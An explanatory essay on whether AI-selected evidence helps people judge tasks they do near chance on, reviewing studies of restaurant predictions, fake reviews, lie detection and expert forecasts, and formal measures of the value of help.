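# Can AI-selected evidence help people judge what they can barely judge alone?

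## The question and the terms it needs

In AI-assisted judgement, a person makes a decision with help from a model. In the most familiar version, the model gives an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. The model can instead select the evidence the person reads and leave the answer to them. The difference matters most for tasks on which people alone do little better than a coin toss and a trained model does much better. The question is whether people improve on such tasks when a model selects their evidence.

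In *Decision-Focused Summarization*, Hsu and Tan (2021) asked paid online workers to predict which of two restaurants would have the higher average rating after fifty reviews on Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses. The restaurants in each pair were in the same city and had the same average over their first ten reviews. Hsu and Tan used only pairs that ended at least one star apart. Because the first ten reviews count towards the fifty, the averages of the forty later reviews had to differ by at least 1.25 stars. The early reviews may well hint at such a large difference, but the ten reviews of one restaurant run to about 1,600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and participants in pilot studies found the full text overwhelming.

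Someone who chooses between two restaurants by tossing a coin will pick the right one half the time. That 50% is the chance level, the score expected from guessing. With four options and one right answer, it is 25%. Unaided accuracy is the share of cases that people judge correctly without a model's help, and it means little until one knows the chance level. When one of two answers is right more often than the other, always choosing it scores above 50%. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) gives an example from A/B tests, which show each visitor to a website one of two versions of a page to find out which version does better. Curated catalogues of such tests consist mostly of wins for the new version, so always picking the new version scores about 75–85% without any skill. On 33 tests where a model was most confident, the model scored 75.8%, while always picking the new version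 would have scored 93.9%. Dooskin's company sells predictions of this kind, but this result counts against its own model.

A score is near chance when it is so close to the chance level that we can't distinguish it from guessing with a modest sample. Suppose somebody scores 55% on the restaurant task. If that means 11 right answers out of 20, it is almost no evidence of skill, because coin flips would do at least that well 41% of the time. That probability falls to 18% for 55 out of 100, and to below 1% for 330 out of 600, which makes luck a poor explanation. Hsu and Tan collected 600 guesses for each type of summary they tried. Their best group scored 54.7%, with a p-value of 0.017, which means that pure guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% about 17 times in 1,000.

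Such calculations usually assume that the guesses are independent. People who read the same misleading sentence tend to make the same mistake, so three guesses on each of 200 pairs can carry less information than single guesses on 600 pairs. Dooskin estimates that 15 experts who judged the same A/B tests, and often agreed with one another, were worth about 1.8 independent experts. A real skill can also be of little use. Someone whose true accuracy is 55% gets, on average, one more answer in twenty right than they would by flipping a coin.

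### Three kinds of help

Now suppose a model has processed all the reviews of both restaurants and the person has not. The model can help by giving the person evidence, an explanation, or the answer itself.

AI-selected evidence is material that a model picks out or condenses for a person to read, without giving the model's own answer. For each restaurant, Hsu and Tan showed a few sentences from the reviews, about 50 tokens in total, and didn't show which restaurant the model favoured. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes the role more generally, saying that an AI system can supply information that helps a person refine a prediction without showing them the system's prediction.

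An explanation is material meant to show why a model predicts what it does. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tried several explanations on another hard task, telling genuine hotel reviews from reviews by people who had only imagined a stay. One version highlighted the ten words that weighed most in the model's calculation. Another added the two most similar reviews from the model's training data, one genuine and one fake.

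Unlike an explanation, which is about the model, selected evidence is about the case. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses a formal framework to argue that an explanation derived from the model cannot bring people closer to the right answer unless they add some intuition about the task. For example, when people judge whether a hotel review is genuine, a highlight on the word "my" shows that the word influenced the model's prediction. They still have to know, or guess, whether people who invent a hotel stay use the word more or less than real guests do.

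A shown answer is the model's prediction, such as "fake" or "restaurant B", displayed to the person who decides. Lai and Tan place kinds of help on a spectrum from full human agency, where people decide entirely on their own, to full automation. Explanations without an answer are closer to full human agency, while a shown answer with a statement of the model's high accuracy is closer to full automation.

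When people see only the evidence a model selected, they have no stated answer to copy. They have to choose an answer based on the sentences, so their accuracy depends partly on how well they read. If they see the model's answer, they can copy it, which is sensible if the model is much better than they are. But a person who always copies adds no judgment of their own and repeats the model's mistakes.

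*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how a person's accuracy can vary when they follow a model only some of the time. If the model is right in 80 of 100 choices between two options, a person who always follows it gets 80 right, while a person who overrides it 10 times gets between 70 and 90 right, depending on which 10 they override.

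Picking the right ten is hard for the very people who need help. Chen and colleagues note that once people see the model's answer to a question with two possible answers, recognising its errors amounts to knowing the right answers. Someone who cannot tell which restaurant will do better has no obvious way to tell when the model has chosen the wrong one.

These kinds of help can overlap. If an explanation marks words that suggest a fake in red and words that suggest a genuine review in green, the reader can count colours and roughly work out the model's answer. In the versions that didn't show the answer, Lai and Tan avoided this by not indicating which kind of review each word suggested. Selected sentences can also give the answer away. Hsu and Tan chose sentences from which their model would predict nearly the same rating as from all ten reviews, so the selection for a restaurant with poor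 prospects may sound worse. A reader who goes by tone still makes the final inference, but partly follows the model without seeing its answer.

### Where the right answers come from

How much AI-selected evidence can help people depends on the task. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) distinguishes two uses of machine learning, "emulating" and "discovering".

Naming the object in a photograph is an emulating task. Crowd workers label the pictures, and researchers train a model to reproduce the labels. If people agree that a picture shows a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so human performance is in effect the upper limit. Lai and colleagues remark that when a model scores above people on such a task, researchers usually take it as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned quirks of the dataset. People need little help with these tasks, except with the volume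 of work.

In a discovering task, the outcome determines the correct answer. For example, a labeller cannot determine from the file whether a defendant on bail will commit a crime. A model trained on many outcomes may find patterns that people do not know or would not believe. In the hotel reviews that Lai and colleagues used, the word "Chicago" suggests that a review is fake, because people who imagine a stay are more likely to name the city than specific places in it. Few readers would think of that, and a reader who sees the word highlighted without an explanation may not understand why.

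Tan illustrates the difference with two reviews in the lecture slides *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions*. One is a furious complaint about a parcel service, which anybody can label as negative. The other is a fake review that praises a Chicago hotel in the voice of a satisfied guest. To label it correctly, a reader has to know who wrote it as well as understand the words.

The restaurant question is also a discovering task, although its answer consists of human opinions. No single person can supply that answer, and the only way to learn it is to wait for forty more reviews.

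Lai and colleagues treat the two uses as ends of a continuum. A model trained on specialists' diagnoses only imitates the specialists, but its patterns may be new to a student. A risk specific to discovered patterns is that they may hold only in the data they came from. Paid writers produced the fake hotel reviews by imagining stays at 20 Chicago hotels, so the clue in the city's name might fail on fakes from another source. A person can see when a model is wrong about a photograph of a dog, but mostly can't do so with a hotel review unless they understand the pattern well enough to see where it would fail.

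### How studies keep score

When a study reports that help "worked", it is easy to confuse measured help, which is the change in accuracy that the help causes, with felt help, which is the usefulness that people report. If readers randomly assigned to see selected sentences score 55% and those assigned to work without them score 51%, the measured help is 4 percentage points, however useful the readers found the sentences.

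Complementarity means that a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. If the person alone scores 60% and the model alone 80%, a joint score of 83% counts as complementarity, but 75% does not, even though the person has gained 15 points. Ferrario and colleagues object that this yes-or-no test ignores both the size of the gain and the effort it took. For example, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined human and model answers and reached 69.3%, which passes the test by 0.4 points because the model alone reached 68.9%.

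The test also applies to people who see only selected evidence, if the model could have answered alone. In the restaurant experiment, the model alone scored 85.5% on the same pairs, while the readers scored 54.7%, far below what complementarity requires.

Reliance is how often a person's decision follows the model's, whether the model is right or wrong. A person who ends up with the model's answer in 90 of 100 cases has a reliance of 90%. Lai and Tan call this "trust". Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, prefer to count only the cases where the person's own first answer differed from the model's. If the person and the model agreed from the start in 60 of the 100 cases, and the person switched to the model's answer in 30 of the other 40, reliance is 75% by this stricter count. The stricter count is more informative, but it requires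 researchers to record people's answers before they see the model's.

People who rely heavily on an accurate model become more accurate, which can look like good judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, treats accepting every answer as mere compliance and calls reliance "appropriate" only when people can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers can check whether people who see only selected evidence make choices that match the model's hidden answer, but a match does not show that they followed the model.

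The share of the gap closed is the gain from help divided by the difference between the comparison group's accuracy and the model's. If people score 50% without help and 55% with it, and the model scores 85%, they have closed 5 of 35 points, or 14% of the gap. The share depends on the comparison group. Hsu and Tan compared their readers with people who read randomly chosen sentences and scored 50.7%, which gives a share of about 11%. It would be 13% if measured from the 50% expected from guessing.

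Guo and colleagues use a similar scale with different end points. It runs from the performance of the person or the model alone, whichever is better, to that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible choice between the two in each case. A person who only matches a superior model therefore scores zero on this scale, despite having closed 100% of the gap on the first.

All these measures count right and wrong answers. Forecasters usually state probabilities instead, which are commonly measured with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives this as the score of an unskilled predictor.

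The score rewards people for stating what they believe. Somebody who picks the right restaurant 55% of the time, and says 0.55 for their pick each time, can expect a score of 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 0.5. If they say 0.9 each time, their expected score is 0.37, which is much worse.

A score of 0 is not a realistic target, because even perfect probabilities score above it when the events are uncertain. For example, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09. The score a forecaster can get without skill also depends on the questions. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), anybody who says 0.05 every time scores 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster with a score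 of 0.10 may therefore be very good or quite poor, depending on how uncertain the questions were.

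## Benchmarks: how well people do unaided, and why so poorly

Without help, people do badly on a wide range of tasks, from spotting lies to predicting the results of experiments in their own field. Guessing scores 50% on some of these tasks and almost nothing on others, so each score below appears with its chance level. A model's score is also included where one exists.

### Lies and fake reviews

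*Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, pooled results from 24,483 judges who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With so many judges, luck can't explain the extra 4 points.

The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. They believed the other 53% of the lies, so they were just 8 percentage points more likely to believe a true statement than a false one. Bond and DePaulo combined many different sets of statements, so no single model score is directly comparable to the 54% average.

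Myle Ott and colleagues created the collection of genuine and fake hotel reviews that Lai and Tan later used. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), they asked three undergraduates to sort 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. The students scored 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1%. Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well as the weakest student about one time in four, but at least as well as the best student only about twice in 1,000 attempts. A classifier that Ott's group trained on the wording of the reviews was right almost 90% of the time. Three students are a small sample, but the control group in Lai and Tan's later experiment also scored close to 50%.

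### Predicting research results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts do better in their own field. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each question described two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into answering requests it should refuse. The researchers said which idea had won on more benchmarks when someone tried both. They worked on topics they knew, and 68% had published on them. They spent an average of 9.1 minutes per question and wrote down their reasons. Wen and colleagues discarded three answers from people who had already read about both ideas, but they don't state whether the researchers could search for related papers.

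Five researchers answered each of 45 questions, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues picked with hindsight, would have raised the score to 60.0%. Wen and colleagues' AI system got 29 right (64.4%). With only 45 questions, these figures are imprecise. The experts' result is consistent with a true accuracy of about 35% to 63%, and random guessing would do at least as well as the system about 4% of the time. The system's 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, from several fields of AI, is much stronger evidence that it has some skill, though there is no human score for the full set.

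The experts didn't agree strongly with each other either. They agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement among reviewers at a large AI conference. But each person's vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

Neuroscientists did better on a test called BrainBench. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) asked people to pick the original from two versions of a recent paper's abstract. A volunteer had changed the results in the other version, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but left the background and methods alone. The 171 participants, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, took the test online and chose correctly 63.4% of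 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the item were counted.

The 15 language models that Luo and colleagues tested averaged 81.4%. Instead of asking each model for an answer, they calculated its perplexity on each version, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, and counted the version with lower perplexity as its choice. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

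The lowest human score comes from *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave each question to an expert in a matching subfield. The experts, about three quarters of whom held doctorates, answered 82 questions correctly (20.25%). The best of 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 25.27% without web search. One expert's answer cites numbered figures in earlier papers, which suggests that the experts could consult the literature.

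The experts' score of 20% is better than guessing, which would earn roughly 10–13% overall. Only 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options. The rest asked for a number or a description, which a guesser would almost never get right. The experts' score was about a tenth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while the neuroscientists' score on BrainBench was 27% of the way.

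The experts then answered the same questions with background notes that other specialists had selected, and got 85 right instead of 82. The models gained about 3 points on average from the same notes, so the notes helped the models more than they helped the experts.

| Task | People | Guessing | People's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and truths (Bond and DePaulo) | 24,483 judges | 50% | 54% | none comparable |
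| Fake hotel reviews (Ott and colleagues) | 3 students | 50% | 53–62% | about 90% |
| AI research ideas (Wen and colleagues) | 25 researchers | 50% | 48.9% (majority vote) | 64.4% |
| Neuroscience results (Luo and colleagues) | 171 neuroscientists | 50% | 63.4% | 81.4% (average) |
| Natural-science experiments (Sehwag and colleagues) | experts by subfield | about 10–13% | 20.25% | 25.27% |

For economics there is a recent model score but no human score to compare it with. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked how large the effects would be. The models could not search the web, and she used only papers released after their training data ended. Because effects are quantities, the closest equivalent to a chance score comes from a rule that needs no knowledge,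 such as always predicting zero. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, against 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15.

Vivalt compares the models with these simple rules, not with people. She notes that earlier research found that human forecasts have predictive power but also systematic errors. Her view that models could improve on human forecasts draws on other tasks, such as forecasting world events.

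### Three causes of scores near chance

People may score near chance because the material doesn't contain the answer, because they give the wrong weight to what they read, including by ignoring clues they don't know about, or because the test's designers removed the clue that everybody would use. These causes can act together, but they have different consequences for anyone who hopes to help people by choosing what they read. For example, if the material doesn't contain the answer, no selection from it will supply one.

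A trial's reported effect depends partly on luck in who took part, which no one can predict from the trial's plan. Vivalt estimated the size of this chance error for the results that came with a standard error. It accounts for about 39% of GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error on those questions, so even a perfect forecaster of the true effects would have missed many of the published numbers.

A model's score limits how much of people's error unpredictability can explain. If a model gets 90% right from a text, the text contains enough information for a reader who knows how to use it to get at least 90% right, so unpredictability can account for at most 10 points of error. The best of Ott's students missed 38 points on the fake reviews, so at least 28 of those points must have another cause. On BrainBench, the neuroscientists missed 36.6 points, and unpredictability can account for at most 18.6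 of them.

This argument assumes that the model worked from the same material as the people. That was not quite true of Wen and colleagues' system, which also searched for earlier papers and summarised them. The argument also assumes that the model found a real pattern rather than memorising the answers or exploiting a flaw in the test. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and a small model they trained without any of the test items also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so odd wording in those sentences can't be the whole explanation.

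It is less clear that people could use the patterns the models found. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also do very well on BrainBench. Their success may depend on regularities that no neuroscientist would recognise as a reason to expect one result over another. Such regularities would be hard to convey to a reader by picking out sentences.

A low model score does not prove that an outcome is unpredictable. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the pairs of research ideas, even with retrieved papers. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners, it scored 77%. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a small model trained on past comparisons scored 77.1% on the paper's own set of idea pairs, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without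 that training. Someone who tested only models without this training might have concluded that the descriptions held little information about which idea would win.

There is some direct evidence that people weigh clues wrongly. Wen and colleagues examined pairs where the more mathematical idea had proved ineffective. The mathematics often misled the experts, but not the system. Such errors probably persist because people lack feedback. The system learned from thousands of comparisons with known outcomes, whereas hotel review readers almost never find out which reviews were fake.

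Results on BrainBench are also weak evidence that people go wrong in ways of their own. Luo and colleagues found that item difficulty for people and for a model correlated at only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.75 between two models. If people and models failed only on inherently unpredictable items, they should mostly fail on the same ones. The evidence is weak because noise in the human scores would also lower the first correlation.

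It is harder to say why people judge lies so poorly. The judges' tendency to believe what they hear lowers their accuracy very little. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, people who could tell lies from truths only as well as these judges, but had no such tendency, would still score about 54%. The judges evidently lacked clues they could use, but without a model score on the same statements, we can't tell whether the clues were missing or the judges overlooked them.

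The restaurant experiment shows how people do without the easy cue. Most people comparing two restaurants would start with the ratings, but Hsu and Tan's pairs had equal ratings. The other tests also remove easy cues. The genuine and fake hotel reviews are all favourable, so their general tone doesn't help. BrainBench's instructions required that nothing else in an abstract give away the change. For SciPredict, reviewers rejected questions whose description already stated the answer and checked that the wrong options were plausible.

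These precautions are sensible, since a test that people can pass by comparing two averages would show little about how well they read. But they make people look worse at judging than they are in daily life. Suppose half the restaurant pairs a diner chooses between have equal ratings, and in the other half the higher-rated restaurant is better 80% of the time. A diner who follows the ratings, and guesses when they are equal, will be right 65% of the time. The same diner would score 50% in an experiment that used only equal pairs.

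The model scored 85.5%, so matching did not make the restaurant outcomes unpredictable. But some of the model's lead over the participants may come from reviews they never saw.

### Knowing which questions one can answer

People who score near chance on average can still answer some questions well, and they may know which ones. Sehwag and colleagues asked their experts to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5.

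Overall accuracy was 20%, so at most about a fifth of the questions can have received the top rating. In one that did, the expert had to give a ratio that physicists had measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert recalled that earlier data from the same experiment had given about 0.4, and answered 0.4. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40.

These experts often could not predict a result, but they had a good idea of when they couldn't. This is useful even if their average accuracy stays low, because a laboratory could act on the predictions that experts call feasible and run the experiment for the others. The models, by contrast, were right about 20% of the time whether or not they called a question feasible, and their average confidence ranged from 3.3 to 4.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the experts.

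However, the models scored higher on the questions that the human experts had rated feasible. The experts' ratings therefore helped identify which questions people or models could answer at all, while the models' own ratings did not. People can contribute this information even when a model predicts as well as they do.

Models' confidence does sometimes track their accuracy. On BrainBench, models were more likely to be right when the two versions differed more in perplexity. In Vivalt's study, models gave both a single number and a range for each effect, and their errors tended to be larger when the range was wider. SciPredict asked models to rate themselves on a scale, which may be a poor way to find out what they can predict, and it tested no model newer than GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries.

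The human result also needs some caution, because a five-point rating can show that people rank questions well but not that they know their actual chance of being right. The ranking may also partly reflect the format. Multiple-choice questions were much easier for the models, and an expert may reasonably rate a question with four options as more feasible than one that requires an exact number.

People may be better at knowing what they can judge on some tasks than on others. A physicist can notice that an established theory or an earlier measurement settles a question, but a reader who doesn't know that "Chicago" is a clue can't tell in a similar way which hotel reviews they can judge. Even among experts, some kinds of self-knowledge help little. The neuroscientists were more often right when they felt confident, but using only the answers from those who claimed the most expertise on an item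 raised accuracy by less than 3 points.

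## Theory: what choosing evidence can add when no information is added

When a model selects sentences from ten reviews, it gives no new information to someone who has read all ten. A perfect reader would gain nothing from the selection, but someone who doesn't know which sentences matter can become much more accurate.

### What evidence is worth to an ideal reader

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value a piece of information by how much it could improve a decision. A decision task consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a person can take, a score for each combination of state and action, and the probability of each state before the person sees any evidence. In the restaurant task, the state is which restaurant, A or B, will end up with the higher rating, and the action is picking one of them. A right pick scores 1 and a wrong pick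 scores 0. Whatever the person sees before choosing, such as the reviews, is called a signal.

Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal reader who knows exactly how often each signal occurs with each state. This reader works out the probability of each state from the signal and takes the action with the best expected score. The reader's average score, R(V), is the best anyone can achieve with signal V. Without a signal, the ideal reader always takes the action that is best on average, which scores R(∅). The value of information is the difference, R(V) − R(∅).

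For the restaurants, R(∅) is 50%. Hsu and Tan's model scored 85.5% from the full set of early reviews. An ideal reader should do at least about as well, so the reviews add at least about 35 points. Evidence can add much less on other tasks. In Dooskin's A/B tests, always picking the new version does so well that evidence can add at most 15–25 points.

In their Proposition 1, Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reader who has the text and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. The proof uses a theorem about "garbling" that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Garbling means producing one signal from another by a process that may add noise or lose detail. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, an ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the original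 signal as with the garbled one, whatever the decision.

The theorem applies in both directions here. Anyone who has the text and the prediction can compute the explanation themselves, so receiving it cannot help them, and it cannot hurt them because they can ignore it. The best achievable score is therefore the same with or without the explanation. By similar reasoning, the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal reader who has everything the model used.

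Selected sentences are also computed from the text, so the result applies to them. If they replace the text, as they did for Hsu and Tan's readers, an ideal reader can do no better than with the full text and may do worse.

But this ideal reader knows much that real people do not. An ideal reader of hotel reviews already knows how strongly the word "Chicago" suggests a fake. If the model picks out a sentence that mentions Chicago, someone who has read the review gets no new text, but does get a new hint that the sentence matters. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects explanations to help people is assuming that people fall short of the ideal.

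*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example. An encrypted message and its decrypted version contain the same information in the standard mathematical sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. By a basic theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on a message can increase that kind of information. But a human reader can use only the decrypted version.

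Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to the prediction rules that a particular reader can use. Their measure is the lowest average error the reader could achieve without the message, minus the lowest the reader could achieve with it. By this measure, decryption creates usable information, and selection can too. However, the measure assumes that readers choose the best rule available to them. It can never be negative, so it doesn't capture cases where a selection misleads people.

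### Ten cues, one of them good

Choosing evidence for a reader can improve their judgement or harm it, as a small example shows. Suppose the reviews of two restaurants contain ten independent cues, each favouring one restaurant. Nine of the cues are right half the time, and one is right 80% of the time. An ideal reader follows only the good cue and is right 80% of the time.

A reader who counts all ten cues equally, picks the restaurant that more of them favour and breaks ties at random is right about 57% of the time. The good cue affects the result only when the other nine split 5–4, which happens in about 49% of cases. The reader is right 65% of the time in those cases and half the time in the rest, where the nine worthless cues determine the choice.

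If a model removes the nine distractions and shows this reader only the good cue, accuracy rises to 80%, even though the model has added no information about the restaurants.

This assumes that the reader knows which outcome the cue predicts. Suppose the good cue is reviewers mentioning long queues, which predicts a higher later rating. A reader who takes long queues as a sign of bad service will expect a lower rating, and will be wrong whenever the cue predicts correctly.

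| What the reader sees | Reads the good cue correctly | Reads it backwards |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cues | 57% | 43% |
| The good cue and two others | 65% | 35% |
| The good cue alone | 80% | 20% |
| One cue picked at random | 53% | 47% |

Selection lowers accuracy from 43% to 20% for the reader who gets the cue's direction wrong, because the irrelevant cues had been diluting the effect of that mistake. Showing the cue alone raises average accuracy from 51% to 56% in a group where 60% of readers interpret it correctly, but lowers average accuracy from 49% to 44% if only 40% do.

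Some evidence suggests that real people resemble the reader who uses too many cues. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people judged whether written, filmed or live statements were honest. People scored at chance when they could use any cue, but they could consistently tell lies from truths when instructed to rely only on how detailed a statement was.

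Zickfeld and Elbæk give figures for two of these studies in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*. In one, people who judged only detail were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who judged four cues. This evidence is weak, since its Bayes factor of 2.45 means that the data were about two and a half times as likely if the number of cues mattered as if it did not. In the other study, the scores were 66.4% and 59.1%, but the single-cue group also received an explicit decision rule. The rule told them what the cue meant, so the instructions did more than narrow their attention.

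Removing the nine bad cues would not help a reader who already ignores them, and irrelevant material does not always distract people. When it weakens the influence of relevant material, psychologists call this the "dilution effect". *The Moral Dilution Effect* notes that earlier researchers found it in judgements as different as product evaluations and probabilities. But when Highhouse, Freier and colleagues asked 796 people to predict students' grades, they could not reproduce it (*Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, 2022).

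### Three values of help

Guo and colleagues define three quantities that separate what help could achieve from what it does achieve. One, the theoretical value, is the most an ideal reader could gain from the full material. In the example, it is 30 points (80 minus 50). It depends only on the task, so researchers can estimate it before they design any help. If it is small, no selection of evidence will help much.

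The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's unaided decisions do not capture. To calculate it, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reader who sees only a person's decisions, and ask how much better that reader would do with the full material. Someone who counts all ten cues is right 57% of the time, which leaves about 23 percentage points to gain.

The behavioural value is how much the help improves people's judgments, measured by assigning the help at random. If a model narrowed the ten cues to three, including the good one, the same reader would go from 57% to 65%, so the behavioural value would be about 8 points out of a possible 23.

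The human-complementary value can be misleading when people are consistently wrong. Someone who sees the good cue but always reads it backwards is right 20% of the time. An ideal reader who knew this could reverse every decision and score 80%, so the human-complementary value is zero. Yet telling the person about the mistake would add 60 percentage points, twice the theoretical value. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretical value when people start out below the no-signal baseline. They see this as a sign of a badly designed task, because people could have improved just by learning how common each outcome was. Learning this would not help much in the example, because both outcomes are equally common and the person has misunderstood the cue.

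### When selection can help

Selected evidence can make someone a better judge only if the material contains a signal, the model finds it, and the reader can interpret it and has not already used it.

People can have many cues to choose from and still lack a useful signal. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on lie detection, describes a meta-analysis of 158 possible cues to lying. Several predicted lying, but so weakly that they were almost useless, so picking the best of them for a reader would achieve little. Verschuere and colleagues' results suggest that detail was an exception, at least in the statements they used.

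Even if the signal exists, the model still has to show it to the reader. In the ten-cue example, one cue picked at random gives an accuracy of only 53%, compared with 57% from counting all ten. A model that shows a single cue has to pick the good one at least a quarter of the time to beat the full set. A selection can therefore be better than random sentences and still be no better than the whole text.

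A model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well it can select evidence. Its accuracy may come from regularities that no selected sentence can convey, as may be true of the BrainBench models trained on reversed text.

Whether readers can interpret a cue depends on what they already know. Guo and colleagues describe an uninformed reader who doesn't know how the evidence relates to the outcome or how reliable the model is. This reader has no grounds for using the evidence or the model, and would need a direct statement such as the probability that the model's prediction is correct. False beliefs can be worse than ignorance. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, people who relied on false signs of lying were less accurate, but relying on genuine signs did not improve accuracy. The participants watched videos with only non-verbal cues, so there may have been too few genuine signs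 to help.

Finally, evidence cannot help a reader who has already used it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people saw a model's prediction and various explanations of it, then judged whether product reviews were favourable. People's own decisions already reflected almost everything in most of the explanations, and these explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. There was more room to help with fake reviews, since people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value.

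A model could take this into account when it selects evidence. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a kind of explanation that scores evidence by how much information it adds about the outcome beyond what people's decisions already reflect, instead of by its influence on the model's prediction. This approach did better than an existing method in the paper's experiments, though the paper calls for tests in real use.

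What a person already knows can make new evidence more valuable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who do not, and they use independent evidence. If one of them flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is 83%. Two flags could therefore justify treatment when one alone might not.

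### When the choice gives away the answer

Selected evidence can also raise accuracy when it is uninformative on its own. Suppose a model follows the good cue, and is therefore right 80% of the time, but shows the reader one of the nine coin-flip cues. It picks one that favours the same restaurant as its answer, which is possible in 511 of 512 cases. A reader who follows that cue will be right almost 80% of the time, because the model's choice of cue reveals its answer.

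An accuracy score can't distinguish this reader from one who saw the good cue. Neither can what Guo and colleagues call the independent value of an explanation, which is how much an ideal reader could gain from the explanation alone. It is about 30 points for either cue. The cues differ in how often they are right when nobody has chosen them to match the model's answer. The good cue is still right 80% of the time, while the other falls to 50%.

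Readers who are accurate because the choice of evidence reveals the model's answer have in effect been shown that answer, but they may feel that they judged the case themselves. A model with the wrong answer could just as easily find a cue to support it, even if that kind of cue is right only half the time.

In practice, selections such as Hsu and Tan's probably give readers real evidence but also leak some information about the model's answer. Showing one cue in favour of each restaurant would make that answer harder to infer, but readers would have to judge which cue was better.

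### Counting the same evidence twice

People can understand each piece of evidence correctly and still combine the pieces badly. One such mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as if it were independent. For example, someone who reads ten reviews and then sees a model's highlights from them may feel that the highlights confirm their impression, although they only repeat what the person has already read.

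Amin and colleagues use a Bayesian model to show when this makes help harmful. A person estimates an unknown quantity from a set of noisy cues, and an AI reports the average of its own set. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Amin and colleagues measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add, and the expected squared error of an ideal estimate is 1 divided by the total precision.

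Suppose a person's background knowledge has a precision of 1, and they have ten cues with a precision of 0.1 each. Their expected error is 0.500. The AI averages five cues of the same quality, but the person already has four of them, so λ is 0.8. An ideal person would give this average little weight because only one of its cues is new. Their error would fall slightly, to 0.493.

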